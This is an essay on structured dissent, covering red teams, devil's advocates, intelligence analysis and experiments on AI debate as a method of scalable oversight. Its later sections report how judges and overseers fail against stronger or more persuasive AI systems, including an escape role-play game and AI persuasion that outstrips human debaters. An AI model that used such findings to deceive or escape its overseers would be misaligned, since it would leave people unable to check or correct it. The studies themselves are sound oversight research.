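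Oren's proposal would be cheap, because red-teaming would be an extra duty for people already in the unit. He wants to use officers, sergeants and civilians from across the unit, including reservists with civilian work experience. Their different preconceptions would meet part of Shryock's requirement. But they would work for the commander whose plan they were criticising, and he would usually have some say over their careers. If they joined the planning at the start, they would also soon have a stake in the plan.

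His evidence is thin. He credits red-team thinking with the deception that kept German troops near Calais in 1944 and, on the word of a retired general, with the success of the 7th Infantry Division in Panama in 1989. He suggests that red teams might have prevented the mistakes in Iraq. He picked these cases after the event, and nobody knows how the plans would have turned out otherwise. He also rejects the idea that AI could do the job, partly because of a now-dated trial, reported in 2023, in which ChatGPT gave sensible recommendations that did not add up to a strategy.

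The army could test the proposal better than an intelligence agency could. Battalions and brigades go through large training exercises against a live opposing force, so the army could give some of them a trained red team and compare their results with those of the others. An agency judging Hamas's intentions clearly learns whether it was right perhaps once in several years.

### An office that always objects

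A standing office and a one-off exercise get a leader's attention in different ways. The Israeli office had a permanent right to write to the leaders, but its notes arrived among many other papers, on a day when they were not deciding anything about Gaza. Leiter's red team had no such right, but it reached the president because he was about to make a decision and his advisers wanted to know what could be wrong with it. This difference arises partly because people read criticism more carefully when they have asked for it.

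This favours one-off exercises, but someone has to think of holding one. Leiter did so because the Abbottabad evidence was obviously uncertain. In September 2023 Israel's leaders saw no particular uncertainty about Hamas, so they had no reason to commission a review. The most dangerous assessments may be those nobody thinks to check, and only a standing office is likely to challenge them.

Neither a one-off exercise nor a standing office guarantees independence. The people who set up a one-off exercise can choose members who will give the answer they want, as the organisers of Team B did. A standing office is harder to pack for a single question, but its members must keep working with the people they criticise. Sternberg and his co-authors write that the Israeli office is meant to shock and unsettle, and that this causes harm over time. Relations with the analysts suffer, and the critic may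 lose his place in discussions where he could still make a difference. They suggest more dialogue with the analysts as a partial remedy. This may keep the critic informed, but it also brings him closer to the views he is supposed to attack.

The other long-term problem is habituation, in which leaders learn to discount an office that always objects. The evidence is mostly testimony from people who worked in such offices and laboratory findings that people often discount a dissenter who is only playing a part. No public study has measured how often the Israeli office objected or how the response changed over the years. Still, habituation could plausibly happen even to a very good office.

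Suppose that 95 of every 100 assessments are right, and that the office objects to four of the five wrong ones and 19 of the right ones. A leader who checked its record would find that 19 of its 23 objections had been mistaken, and might well stop reading them. That would be an error, because an objection raises the chance that the assessment is wrong from 5 per cent to about 17. In the border crisis, where it was worth mobilising at any chance above 10 per cent, an objection could give the leader good reason to act even though most of the office's objections were mistaken.

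If a red team objected to every assessment, readers would learn even less from an objection than from the alarm raised by Team B's known pessimists. The head of the Israeli red team says that he was making his own "central claim" in September 2023, but his readers knew that disagreeing was his job, so they could not easily tell a routine objection from one he would have made in any post. He could have helped them by attaching a probability to his warning or saying how it differed from previous ones.

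Wilson's 1975 proposal deals with part of this problem. It would have reserved the devil's advocate for papers where a mistake would do serious harm, so objections would have been rarer and nobody would have had to doubt an assessment before it was challenged. The belief that Hamas was deterred would easily have qualified, since Israel had moved troops and analysts away from Gaza because of it. But someone would still have had to recognise it as an assessment that could be wrong, and by 2023 most of Israel's leaders treated it as a fact.

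## Experiments on assigned and sincere dissent

Nobody can know how Israel's leaders would have treated the devil's advocate's warnings of September 2023 if they had come from an officer without that job, but an experimenter can give people identical arguments and change only what they believe about the person making them. Researchers have run such experiments, and many simpler ones, over the past half-century.

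### Devil's advocates and rival plans

In many of the early experiments, business strategy researchers compared the devil's advocate, who only criticizes a plan, with dialectical inquiry, in which critics start from the opposite assumptions, build a complete rival plan, and debate it against the original before anyone decides. Richard Mason published the best-known early study of dialectical inquiry in 1969. Project Solarium had used a similar method in 1953.

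Charles Schwenk's 1990 meta-analysis of the existing experiments found that people who heard a devil's advocate made better judgments than people who did not, according to De Dreu and Weingart (2003). *Structured Conflict Approaches used in Strategic Decision Making*, Jerry Fjermestad's review of 52 studies since Mason's, found that experiments favoured the devil's advocate, while case studies inside organisations supported dialectical inquiry.

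The case studies may overstate the value of dialectical inquiry, since an organisation that has spent weeks on two rival plans will probably think the effort worthwhile. But many of the experiments gave it little chance to work. In a common design, participants predict a number from a few indicators over many rounds, and a formula known to the experimenter determines the right answer. This makes the predictions easy to score but leaves little room for rival strategies. Schweiger and Finger (1984) also found signs that the order in which people saw the material affected the results, and doubted that earlier experiments had set up the two procedures properly.

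Groups working on less tidy problems also did fairly well with a devil's advocate. In *Formalized Dissent and Cognitive Complexity in Group Processes and Performance*, Stone, Sivitanides and Magro gave 25 groups a complex planning task. The groups with a devil's advocate produced better assumptions than those using dialectical inquiry, but took longer to produce a plan. *Uncovering hidden profiles* used a task in which each member held a clue that the others lacked, so the group could find the best option only by sharing their clues. Groups with a devil's advocate made better decisions than groups that talked freely, but had more personal friction. That friction would matter more to a president, who has to work with the same advisers for years.

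George and Stern, in *Harnessing Conflict in Foreign Policy Making*, thought that devil's advocacy gave presidents some help against conformity but was hard to put into practice. The experiments support the claim that it helps somewhat. If nobody else will object, it is probably better to assign someone to do it.

### The same words from a sincere dissenter

Charlan Nemeth, a psychologist at Berkeley, asked whether a sincere critic does more good than one playing a part. *How to Make the Best Decisions* (*Spirituality & Health*, 2018) gives her account of one experiment. Each participant considered a compensation case and learned on the first ballot that two other people also favoured a low payment. In one version a further person, B, agreed with them. In the others B argued for a high payment, either as B's real opinion or because the experimenter had asked B to play devil's advocate. The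 experimenters scripted all the messages, so B's arguments were identical whether the dissent was sincere or assigned. Afterwards each participant listed her thoughts about the case, and the researchers counted them, separating her own ideas from paraphrases of what others had said.

Nemeth, Brown and Rogers (2001) reported in *Devil's advocate versus authentic dissent* that a devil's advocate seemed to prompt people mainly to think of further reasons for the view they already held. If so, an assigned critic might make a group more confident in a mistake.

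In that comparison, participants did not know what the devil's advocate really thought. Nemeth and her colleagues therefore ran another, in which some participants knew that he agreed with the case he had to argue, some knew that he disagreed, and some did not know. This time they measured the number and quality of the solutions participants proposed. A sincere minority did better than all three kinds of devil's advocate, including the one who believed what he was saying.

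Nemeth said in Behavioral Scientist's *Stop Playing Devil's Advocate, and Other Advice for Better Decision Making* that someone who truly disagrees stimulates your thinking, and that you can't argue with a person who is pretending. This explains the result for an assigned critic who doesn't believe his case better than the result for one who does. Perhaps the assignment alone makes people treat the objection as a procedural step that is over once the critic has spoken.

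These experiments measured thoughts and solutions, so they don't show that sincere dissent leads to more correct decisions. Schulz-Hardt, Brodbeck and colleagues tested this more directly by giving groups a problem with a right answer that no member could find alone. Groups hardly ever solved it when all their members began by preferring the same wrong option. Groups whose members sincerely preferred different options before the discussion solved it significantly more often, even when none of them had started with the right answer, mainly because they discussed the problem more intensively.

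A leader can therefore benefit from her advisers' disagreement without knowing which of them is right. But she can't order people to disagree sincerely. She could choose advisers who are likely to differ and ask each for a written view before the meeting, so that she sees any real disagreement before they start to defer to one another.

### George Ball in 1965

Writers often use George Ball's part in Johnson's debates on Vietnam to illustrate the weakness of role-played dissent. In October 1964 Ball wrote a long memorandum questioning the assumptions behind American policy, but it did not reach Johnson until early 1965. Ball kept writing, and on 21 July 1965, when Johnson was considering McNamara's proposal to more than double the American force, Johnson let him make his case. Ball argued that the United States could not win and should accept the consequences of withdrawing. The other senior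 advisers disagreed, and a week later Johnson announced an increase from 75,000 troops to 125,000.

Johnson called Ball his devil's advocate. Ball wrote in his 1982 memoirs that this gave outsiders a harmless explanation if they heard that he opposed the policy. He said he was irritated by academics who later took the label literally. He was therefore like the devil's advocate in Nemeth's experiments who was known to believe his case but still stimulated people less than a plain dissenter did.

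However, Ball was sincere, and the people in the room knew it, so role-playing can hardly be the main reason he failed to persuade them. There are several other explanations. Ball worked mostly on Europe and trade and had little staff for Vietnam, while McNamara had the whole Pentagon. By July the bombing had been going on for months and American combat troops were already ashore, so Ball was arguing for a retreat.

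Ball may also have been telling the president something he already believed. In a recorded telephone call with McGeorge Bundy in May 1964, Johnson said that he did not think Vietnam was worth fighting for and did not think the United States could get out. If he still thought so in 1965, he stayed in the war because of the damage he expected from leaving, both at home and among America's allies. Ball argued that failing to defeat guerrillas would damage American standing more than withdrawal would, but he did not convince Johnson.

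The counter-argument seems stronger when applied to the decision itself. Ball's label as the official doubter may have made it easier for Johnson to say he had heard the other side, but removing it would probably not have changed Johnson's mind. Johnson shut out Humphrey, who had no such label, so the label may have kept Ball in the discussions.

### Scoring evidence against several explanations

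Intelligence agencies have also tried to get a single analyst to do some of the work of a rival adviser. Their best-known method is the analysis of competing hypotheses, which the CIA veteran Richards Heuer devised to stop analysts from collecting evidence only for the explanation they already favour. The analyst lists the possible explanations across the top of a table and the evidence down the side, then rates how consistent each item is with each explanation, from −2 to 2. Only the negative ratings count, and the analyst chooses the explanation with the least evidence against it.

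*Boosting intelligence analysts' judgment accuracy* (Mandel, Karvetski and Dhami, 2018) gives an example of how the method can go wrong. If one explanation has ratings of 2, 2, 2, 2 and −2, and another has 0, 0, 1, 0 and −1, the method prefers the second, although almost nothing supports it.

In the border crisis, suppose the leader's analyst initially puts the chance of attack at 5 per cent, and then finds four independent signs, each of which would appear 90 per cent of the time before an attack and 45 per cent of the time before an exercise. None is clearly inconsistent with an exercise, so they might add nothing to the score. But each sign doubles the odds of an attack, and by Bayes' rule the four together raise the chance to about 46 per cent.

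Mandel and colleagues tested the method on 50 British intelligence analysts, who had been in the job for 14 months on average. They randomly assigned half to learn and use it and half to work in their own way. Each analyst used twelve facts about a detained man to estimate the chances that he belonged to each of four tribes, which made up 5, 20, 30 and 45 per cent of the local population. If the facts are treated as independent, Bayes' rule gives the correct answers as 8, 15, 46 and 31 per cent.

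| Measure | Own method | Competing hypotheses |
|---|---|---|
| Sum of the four probabilities (should be 100 per cent) | 154 per cent | 177 per cent |
| Average error in each probability | 21 points | 26 points |
| Correlation between ratings of how useful each fact was and its actual usefulness | 0.17 | 0.68 |

The method made analysts much better at recognising which facts were informative, but it did not make their probabilities more accurate. The results in the first two rows were worse with the method, although the differences are small enough to be chance. Among the analysts who used it, those who were better at spotting useful facts were no more accurate.

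The two groups may also have worked more similarly than intended. Dhami, Belton and Mandel (2019), in *The "analysis of competing hypotheses" in intelligence analysis*, studied the analysts' written work from the same experiment. Four-fifths of the analysts who had not learned the method drew up a similar table, and most of those who had learned it ignored the instruction to count only evidence against each explanation. The experiment is therefore a fair test of training analysts in the method, but a weaker test of the method when followed exactly.

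Later experiments also produced unfavorable results for the method. Karvetski and Mandel (2020), in *Coherence of probability judgments from uncertain evidence*, gave 227 Canadian graduates more realistic evidence, with vague wording and informants of varying reliability. The participants had to decide whether graffiti was by a gang or a street artist. Those who used the method were no more consistent than those who did not. An earlier experiment that Karvetski and Mandel describe found that users tended to count two perfectly correlated facts as separate pieces of evidence.

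In *Test of the analysis of competing hypotheses in legal decision-making*, Maegherman, Ask and colleagues taught 191 law students either the analysis of competing hypotheses or general facts about bias, then had them investigate a suspect. Both groups mostly chose questions that could clear him and reached similar views of his guilt. Only about a third of the students taught the method used its table.

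### What did improve the estimates

Part of the table's layout may be at fault. Dhami, Belton and colleagues (2024), in *Effects of task structure and confirmation bias in alternative hypotheses evaluation*, gave 161 university students and staff a puzzle with two explanations and twelve items of evidence. Of those who saw the standard table, 62 per cent chose the answer that follows from counting only supporting evidence. When the researchers turned the table on its side, with the evidence across the top, the figure fell to 39 per cent. This is a large effect for such a small change, but it comes from only one puzzle.

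Brief training also helped. Mandel (2015), in *Instruction in information structuring improves Bayesian judgment in intelligence analysts*, showed 43 analysts how to lay out a probability problem so that the numbers were easier to combine. The share who consistently chose the category they had judged more probable rose from 53 to 83 per cent. Mandel tested them immediately after the lesson, so the study doesn't show how long the improvement lasted.

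In the experiment with the tribes, the largest gains in accuracy came from arithmetic done after the analysts had finished. Adjusting each analyst's four probabilities to add up to 100 per cent cut the average error from 23 points to 15. Averaging the adjusted answers of all 50 analysts cut it to 9, and averaging just three analysts gave most of that further benefit.

These gains look less impressive beside simple alternatives. Guessing 25 per cent for every tribe would have given an average error of 13.5 points, and ignoring all twelve facts and repeating the tribes' shares of the population would have given one of 9.5. The pooled judgment of 50 professionals was therefore hardly better than the population figures. Still, averaging separate estimates from two or three people takes little effort, and competitive analysis produces separate estimates anyway.

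### From students and analysts to presidents

Students can be a poor guide even to professional analysts. Dhami and Belton's team also gave their puzzle, in the standard table, to 62 Dutch military analysts and officer cadets. Only 19 per cent gave the answer that comes from counting supporting evidence alone, the bias that Heuer's method is supposed to correct, compared with 62 per cent of the university group. Two-thirds weighed the evidence on both sides, and 83 per cent changed their answer appropriately when the credibility of the evidence changed. But the puzzle told them in advance which explanation each item supported. In October 1973 and September 2023, the hard part for analysts was working out whether troop movements or men with maps at a fence were consistent with an enemy who did not want war.

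More than half of the university participants and 68 per cent of the Dutch group also gave the two explanations probabilities that added up to more than 100 per cent. A head of government may well make the same error, but her staff can correct the arithmetic before she sees it, so the findings about combining estimates are the easiest to apply.

The findings about how people respond to dissenters are harder to apply. In Nemeth's experiment, the participant had one vote among equals and knew that most people agreed with her. A president's advisers cannot outvote him, and they may agree with him only because he is the president. Fjermestad noted that leadership is clearly involved in the case studies but missing from the experiments. *Experiential Effects of Dialectical Inquiry, Devil's Advocacy and Consensus Approaches* (Schweiger, Sandberg and Rechner, 1989) came closer by studying rising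 middle managers who did strategic planning, but the managers were still working on an exercise.

Evidence from real organisations doesn't fill the gap. *The impact of strategic dissent on organizational outcomes* (2018), a meta-analysis of 78 articles, begins by noting that four decades of research had produced no consistent findings on whether disagreement about strategy among managers helps a firm. Cause and effect are also hard to separate in such studies, because managers probably argue more when a firm is already in trouble.

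A president also knows his dissenters. He has heard their earlier warnings, remembers which came true, and may suspect their motives, whereas Nemeth's participants knew nothing about B beyond a few scripted messages. A sincere dissenter with a good record could therefore be more persuasive than in the laboratory, while one who has been complaining for a year could be easier to dismiss. The label might also have less effect, since a president can often tell whether someone he has worked with for years is sincere.

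## Experiments in which AI systems debate before a judge

A president may be able to read his human advisers, but he can't read an AI system the same way, because it will argue either side of most questions if instructed to. The proposal for AI debate has two AI systems argue for opposing answers before a judge who knows less than they do. It relies on competition between the systems rather than their sincerity. The idea is that each system can win by exposing the other's mistakes.

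AI debate is a method of scalable oversight, which means supervising AI systems on tasks the supervisor cannot fully check. The judge is therefore in roughly the position of a leader with an AI adviser, except that in experiments the researchers usually know the right answer.

### How the procedure works

Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018), in *AI safety via debate*, set out five steps:

1. Both systems see a question.
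2. Each states an answer.
3. They take turns making short statements, up to a fixed limit.
4. A human judge reads the exchange and decides who won, following an instruction such as "The winner is the agent who said the most useful true thing."
5. One system's win is the other's loss, so each tries to make its own victory as likely as possible.

"AI Safety via Debate" gives the example of a judge who asks where to go on holiday. One system says Alaska and the other says Bali, which she prefers because it sounds warmer. The first system points out that her passport won't arrive in time for Bali, and the second replies that an express service takes only two weeks. The debate ends when one system has nothing left to say that would change her mind. She doesn't need to know about passports at the start, and she doesn't have to hear every argument about beaches and weather, because the systems follow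 a single line of dispute.

A short debate can provably settle some questions that are too large for the judge to check directly. Suppose a system claims to have counted the prime numbers below a million. The judge can test whether one number is prime but cannot test them all. The system must split its total into a count for each half of the range, and if the total is wrong, at least one of those counts must be wrong too. The opponent says which half is wrong, the system splits that half in two, and they continue. After about twenty rounds they disagree about a single number, which the judge tests. An opponent who can count the primes correctly can therefore always expose a false total.

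Irving and colleagues generalise this with complexity theory, which sorts problems by the computing resources they need. A lone adviser has to find an argument that convinces the judge. In a debate of two statements, the argument must still convince her after every possible reply, and such an argument is much harder to find for a false answer. If the debate can run for many rounds, a judge who can make only quick checks can decide any question in PSPACE, the class of problems a computer could solve with a reasonable amount of memory, however long it took. Without debaters, the same judge could answer only questions that are quick to solve.

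The proof assumes that both systems argue perfectly and that the judge never gets a small question wrong. The original version also required an honest system to simulate astronomically long calculations. *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2023) presents versions of debate in which the honest side needs only a manageable number of steps, even if the dishonest side uses far more.

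For ordinary arguments, debate depends on a claim that Irving and colleagues treat as something to test: "In the debate game, it is harder to lie than to refute a lie." The claim holds for prime numbers because a false total always contains a false part, but it is less obviously true of statements about a foreign general's intentions. In *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling*, Leike and colleagues (2018) asked whether it would hold for statements that are hard to fact-check, and whether people could judge a debate accurately if the debaters were much better than them at persuasion and deception. The later experiments are largely attempts to answer those two questions.

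The only experiment in the 2018 paper used pictures of handwritten digits. Two programs argued about which digit a picture showed by revealing pixels to a simple classifier. When the classifier saw six pixels, debate raised its accuracy from 59.4 to 88.9 per cent. But the programs could not falsify the pixels, and Irving and colleagues made such reliable evidence a condition of the whole method. They wrote that two systems cannot usefully debate whether a coin landed heads if nobody ever reveals the coin.

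They also meant debate mainly as a way to train AI systems. After many judged debates, a system would have learned that false answers lose, and it could then answer without debating. A leader who listened to two systems argue about a live decision would be using debate differently. The experiments described here mostly test this second use, because the researchers instructed existing models to debate and did not train them for it.

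### The first human judges

In 2022 Alicia Parrish and colleagues gave people hard reading-comprehension questions about a story, with arguments for the competing answers, and found that debates of one or two turns did not help. A year later Julian Michael and colleagues, in *Debate helps supervise unreliable experts* (2023), found that debate made judges more accurate on questions from the same collection. Arnesen, Rein and Michael, in *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (2024), attribute the difference to the set-up. Michael's judges could not read the story at all, but they could question the debaters and decide when each debate ended.

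In *Debating with more persuasive LLMs leads to more truthful answers* (2024), Akbir Khan and colleagues tested several large language models as debaters and found that both human and AI judges became more accurate as the debaters grew stronger. They compared debate with consultancy, in which the judge hears from only one system. Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025) report in *Confirmation bias* that Khan's team found judges agreed more with stronger consultants and were less accurate as a result.

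These results encouraged people who hoped to supervise systems more capable than themselves. But the debaters could quote a story that the judge could not read, so they helped partly by finding the right passage. Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal note in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) that debate's advantage weakened when judges could see the passage. Zachary Kenton and colleagues (2024) found that debate did not consistently help AI judges who had the same information as the debaters. A leader is more like the judge who could not read the story, because she has not read the intercepts. But the intercepts, unlike the story, may not contain the answer.

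### Judges with opinions of their own

A leader also starts with beliefs about the neighbour. *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (Rahman, Issaka and colleagues, 2025) tested debate on people with strong prior views. Half of its 68 judges held mainstream beliefs about COVID-19 and half held sceptical ones. Experts had checked the study's 121 claims against scientific papers. In debates, one copy of OpenAI's GPT-4o argued that a claim was true and another argued that it was false, over three rounds in which the judge could question them. In consultancy sessions, a single copy argued for an assigned side. Judges gave an answer before and after each session.

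| Judges | Correct before and after debate | Correct before and after consultancy |
|---|---|---|
| All | 63.2 → 70.1 per cent | 61.4 → 60.0 per cent |
| Mainstream beliefs | 64.2 → 71.1 per cent | 63.4 → 55.9 per cent |
| Sceptical beliefs | 62.0 → 69.0 per cent | 59.3 → 64.3 per cent |

Debate led by ten points overall. Among sceptics, it led by less than five points, and the difference was not statistically significant (p = 0.2, meaning that chance alone would produce a gap at least this large about one time in five). Sceptics also improved when they heard a single consultant.

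Much of debate's advantage among mainstream judges came from protecting those who were already right. Mainstream judges went from right to wrong in 9 per cent of debates, compared with 23 per cent of all consultancy sessions, in which a single AI system argued for one answer. When judges began with the correct answer and the consultant argued against it, in a session of about eleven minutes, only 49 per cent of all judges and 40 per cent of mainstream judges kept their answer.

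Debate also made the judges' confidence more realistic, though not by enough to be very useful to someone who needs a probability. Rahman and colleagues measured this with the Brier score, the average squared gap between a stated probability and the truth, where lower is better. Debate judges scored 0.231 and consultancy judges 0.335, while answering "fifty-fifty" to every claim would score 0.25.

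Carro, Mester and colleagues published a larger test, with 507 human judgments, in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (October 2026). They wrote pairs of true and false statements about ten unfamiliar developments in science and technology, such as mirror life (hypothetical organisms built from mirror-image versions of natural molecules). About half the judges started with a false general belief about the topic. Two copies of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 debated for three turns each, with a limit of 100 words a turn.

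Judges who read a debate on their question rose from 41.3 to 57.6 per cent correct, a statistically significant gain (p = 0.028). Judges who heard a consultant went from 51.3 to 48.8 per cent, a change well within chance. This is good evidence that the debates corrected some people's mistakes, but weaker evidence that debate leaves people with reliable answers, because the debate group happened to start well below the 50 per cent expected from guessing. The debate group's percentages fit about 92 people, which gives a margin of error of roughly ten points either way, so its final score is not clearly better than guessing. The nine-point gap between the two groups at the end could also be chance.

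Carro and colleagues also asked some judges about a claim related to the one debated, to see whether a correction on one would carry over to the other. Accuracy rose from 50.6 to 58.4 per cent, but the increase was not statistically significant. Judges who were unsure beforehand gained more than confident ones, but this difference was not significant either.

When the researchers combined the separate answers of several judges, giving more weight to the confident ones, accuracy rose from 45.8 to 65.3 per cent, a significant gain. Letting judges talk to one another after the debate added nothing. About 61 per cent of all judgments made after a debate were right, compared with 74 per cent of those from judges who put their confidence at 75 or more out of 100. A leader might therefore do better to have several members of her staff read a debate and write down their verdicts separately than to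 read it alone. This agrees with the earlier finding that averaging a few analysts' estimates helps.

### AI systems as judges

Human judges are slow and expensive, and Irving and colleagues expected that trained models would judge most debates. Carro and colleagues also tested AI judges, using models weaker than Claude Opus 4.5 on standard benchmarks. When the judges weren't told what to believe, most were right so often before the debate that it could hardly improve their accuracy.

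| AI judge | Correct before the debate | Correct after | Statistically significant? |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 85 per cent | 90 per cent | Yes |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 93 per cent | 96 per cent | No |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 92 per cent | 91 per cent | No |
| GPT-4o | 86 per cent | 85 per cent | No |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 85 per cent | 79 per cent | No (p = 0.068) |
| Gemma-3-4B, a small open model | 72 per cent | 48 per cent | Yes |

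The researchers also instructed AI judges to hold a true or false general belief, as the human judges did. Debate significantly helped GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Pro but had little effect on GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Flash or Claude Sonnet 4. Claude Sonnet 4 judges told to hold a false belief fell from 13 to 8 per cent correct after the debate. These results are hard to interpret because the judges probably knew most of the facts already and were following an instruction to believe otherwise. They may reflect how well a model plays a part more than how well it weighs evidence.

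Elasky and colleagues avoided this problem by using tasks that were hard for the judge, including 976 programming tasks and 120 visual puzzles from the ARC-AGI-2 benchmark. The judge could see the whole problem, and the researchers could check every solution automatically. The procedure is also closer to what a leader might want. A proposer offers a solution, a critic argues for or against it, and a weaker model, the judge, decides whether it is correct. Neither the proposer nor the critic has to defend an answer it would not choose.

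The comparison was open consultancy, in which the proposer argues for its own answer without a critic. Elasky and colleagues scored judges by macro-F1, which averages one score for right solutions and one for wrong solutions. Each score combines the share of those solutions the judge identified with how often the judge was correct when it gave that verdict. A judge that approves everything scores badly because it identifies no wrong solutions.

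| Proposer and critic | Judge | Change in score with a critic | Judge checked the answer itself, without and with a critic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Claude Opus 4.5 | +15.7 points | 100 → 100 per cent |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Gemini 3 Flash | +14.0 points | 88 → 91 per cent |
| Qwen3.5-122B | Qwen3.5-35B | +14.0 points | 99 → 98 per cent |
| gpt-oss-120B | gpt-oss-20B | +1.4 points (not significant) | 82 → 31 per cent |
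| Qwen3.5-35B | Qwen3-4B | −0.2 points (not significant) | 67 → 53 per cent |

The critic helped in the three of five pairings where it was better than the unaided judge at telling right solutions from wrong ones. In those three, the judge treated the critic's objections as claims to check. In the other two, the critic was no better than the judge. The judge also checked less of the work itself when a critic was present, and often just summarised what the critic said. Israel's analysts may have relied on their devil's advocate in the same way before October 2023.

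Where the critic helped, the judge wrongly approved 7 to 10 percentage points fewer solutions and rejected about as many good ones as before. Almost all the benefit came from the critic's first statement. Adding rebuttals left the judge's verdict the same in 94 to 99 per cent of cases. A second consultant, tested only on the programming tasks, did not help as much as the critic, so the gain there did not come only from using more computing power.

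This is the most encouraging of the recent results, but it comes from only five pairings, and the three that worked were also the most capable. The gain for the larger Qwen model fell from 14.0 to 7.3 points when the researchers used a simpler instruction for the judge. They also say they have not shown that the method works where nobody can check the answer by running a program. Few objections to a war plan are as decisive as finding a case in which a piece of code fails.

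### Simply believing the system

Most of the experiments with human judges made consultancy look worse than it would be in practice. In the work of Michael, Khan, Rahman and Carro, the researchers told the consultant to argue for the wrong answer about half the time. This balances the comparison with debate, but people would not keep using an adviser that was wrong that often. Recchia and colleagues identified this weakness in July 2025. They knew of no published test with human judges and a modern frontier model in which any oversight method had beaten open consultancy, where the system argues for the answer it prefers.

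The figures that Rahman and colleagues published show that whether debate beats consulting a single AI depends on how often that AI is right. Their judges reached the right answer in about 84 per cent of sessions when the consultant was right and in about 37 per cent when it was wrong. If the consultant is right in a share q of cases, the judges' expected accuracy is therefore about 37 + 47q per cent. When q is about 0.7, this equals the 70 per cent that judges achieved after debates. With a consultant that was right 90 per cent of the time, judges would score about 79 per cent, or 90 per cent if they believed everything it said. Real judges would probably trust such a consultant more than Rahman's judges did, so the exact figures are uncertain, but a leader whose system is usually right could easily do worse by holding a debate.

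Recchia and colleagues ran two experiments with a realistic AI consultant. In the first, 192 people answered questions on law, medicine and Lojban, an invented language, after talking to an AI system that was right on three questions out of four. They knew that it was usually but not always right. Half of them first read AI-written arguments for both possible answers, in effect a very short debate. People were right on 55 per cent of questions before they talked to the system and 71 per cent afterwards, but the system alone would have scored 75. Those who read both arguments scored 73 per cent and the others 69, but the researchers found no significant overall benefit from the arguments.

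The arguments did help when the system was wrong, although the researchers had not planned this analysis in advance. Kenton and colleagues had found something similar with AI judges, but their judges also did worse when the system was right. Better judgments when the system is wrong could justify a debate even if average accuracy did not improve. In the border crisis, the leader might accept some extra false alarms in return for catching a few of the system's worst mistakes, but she would need to know roughly how many of each to expect.

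The second experiment gave people more time and better pay. Over several weeks, 106 freelancers each answered 48 questions. For each question, they read an answer from GPT-4, which was again right 75 per cent of the time, and then researched online for about 20 minutes. Half also received a list of questions, written by the same model, to guide their research. This group scored 73 per cent and the others 74. Experts thought that only about 40 per cent of the suggested questions would have helped a non-expert. Ten people who worked without AI also averaged 73 per cent, and two of them beat all 106 freelancers who had seen GPT-4's answers.

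Worryingly, people in both groups were more confident in the system's answer after their research, even when it was wrong. This points to confirmation bias, the tendency to look for and believe evidence that supports what one already thinks. Recchia and colleagues suggest that finding support for any one of the system's claims may have raised people's trust in its conclusion. A leader who has read the primary adviser's report before the rival speaks would be in the same position. The researchers add that a judge can be biased even without seeing the system's answer, if she can guess it.

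In a 2022 experiment by Samuel Bowman and colleagues, people talking to a model outperformed both the model and people working alone. A later reanalysis found that, on questions of factual knowledge, participants who talked to the model for longer did worse. People may have answered for themselves when they knew the answer and trusted the model when they didn't. That strategy outperforms the model only while people know things that the model does not.

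The findings of Recchia and colleagues come from GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, which are now old, and from simpler methods than a full debate. Neither limitation removes the problem. Elasky and colleagues did get better results than with open consultancy, but they used AI judges and answers that a program could check. The October 2026 study used human judges, but its consultant argued for an assigned answer, so the comparison that matters most to a leader remains unresolved.

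### When the debaters outgrow the judge

The gap between adviser and judge will probably widen as AI systems improve. Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025) tried to calculate the effect in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*. They had AI models play four games, including debate, in which an overseer tries to catch or resist a stronger system. They rated each model separately in each role on the Elo scale used in chess. If the overseer's rating is G and its opponent's is H, the overseer wins with probability 1 / (1 + 10^((H − G)/400)). It has a 50 per cent chance of winning when the ratings are equal and about a 9 per cent chance when it is 400 points behind.

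Engels and colleagues then fitted lines relating these ratings to each model's general ability, and used the lines to project success rates at a gap of 400 points in general ability. Debate had the highest projected rate, at 51.7 per cent, while a judge who chose between two debaters at random would be right half the time. The other rates were 13.5 per cent for a party game about finding a hidden traitor, 10.0 per cent for spotting malicious code, and 9.4 per cent for a role-play in which an AI tries to escape from its developers. All four rates fell further when the system under supervision was stronger.

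These rates are projections, and the results of the debates themselves were milder. More capable debaters were no better at defeating the judge, but more capable judges did better. This suggests that improving the judge may be worthwhile even if the debaters improve too. Recchia and colleagues point out that the questions stayed equally hard throughout. The stronger judges may have known more of the answers without being better at following a debate. If a leader's questions get harder as her advisers improve, the result may not carry over.

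Engels and colleagues also studied supervision in stages, in which a trusted system supervises a slightly stronger one, which then supervises one stronger still. Every stage has to succeed, so two stages that each work 72 per cent of the time succeed together only about 52 per cent of the time. Smaller steps therefore help only if they make each stage much more reliable.

### Persuasion without truth

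The second question that Leike and colleagues raised, about debaters with superior powers of persuasion, already applies to current AI systems. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared AI systems with human persuaders in almost 19,000 text conversations, mostly about British policy issues. The humans included 56 elite competitive debaters, four of them world champions, who chose the issues and had paid time to prepare. They moved people's opinions by 8.3 points on a 100-point scale, compared with a neutral chat. The AI systems moved opinions 4.6 points further. None of the 275 human persuaders in the first two studies did better than the AI average. In a separate test, AI raised over three times as much extra money for a charity as professional canvassers.

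The systems seem to have won mainly by making more claims. They made about 37 checkable claims per conversation, and when the researchers limited them to human speed and message length, this fell to about 12 and their advantage over coached debaters disappeared. The total number of claims a speaker made predicted their persuasiveness better than the number of accurate claims did. People were also poor at noticing errors, since the share of false claims had almost no relation to whether they felt their partner had lied (a correlation of 0.05). The effects mostly wore off within ten months, but that is too late for a leader in a crisis, who decides within hours.

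In Hackenburg and colleagues' study, each participant heard from a single persuader with no opponent, and the researchers measured changes of opinion rather than correct answers, so the study did not test debate. In a debate, two equally persuasive systems might cancel each other out, so that the judge's decision depends on which side is right. Khan and colleagues found that judges were more accurate when debaters were more persuasive, which supports this hope, at least where debaters had a text to quote.

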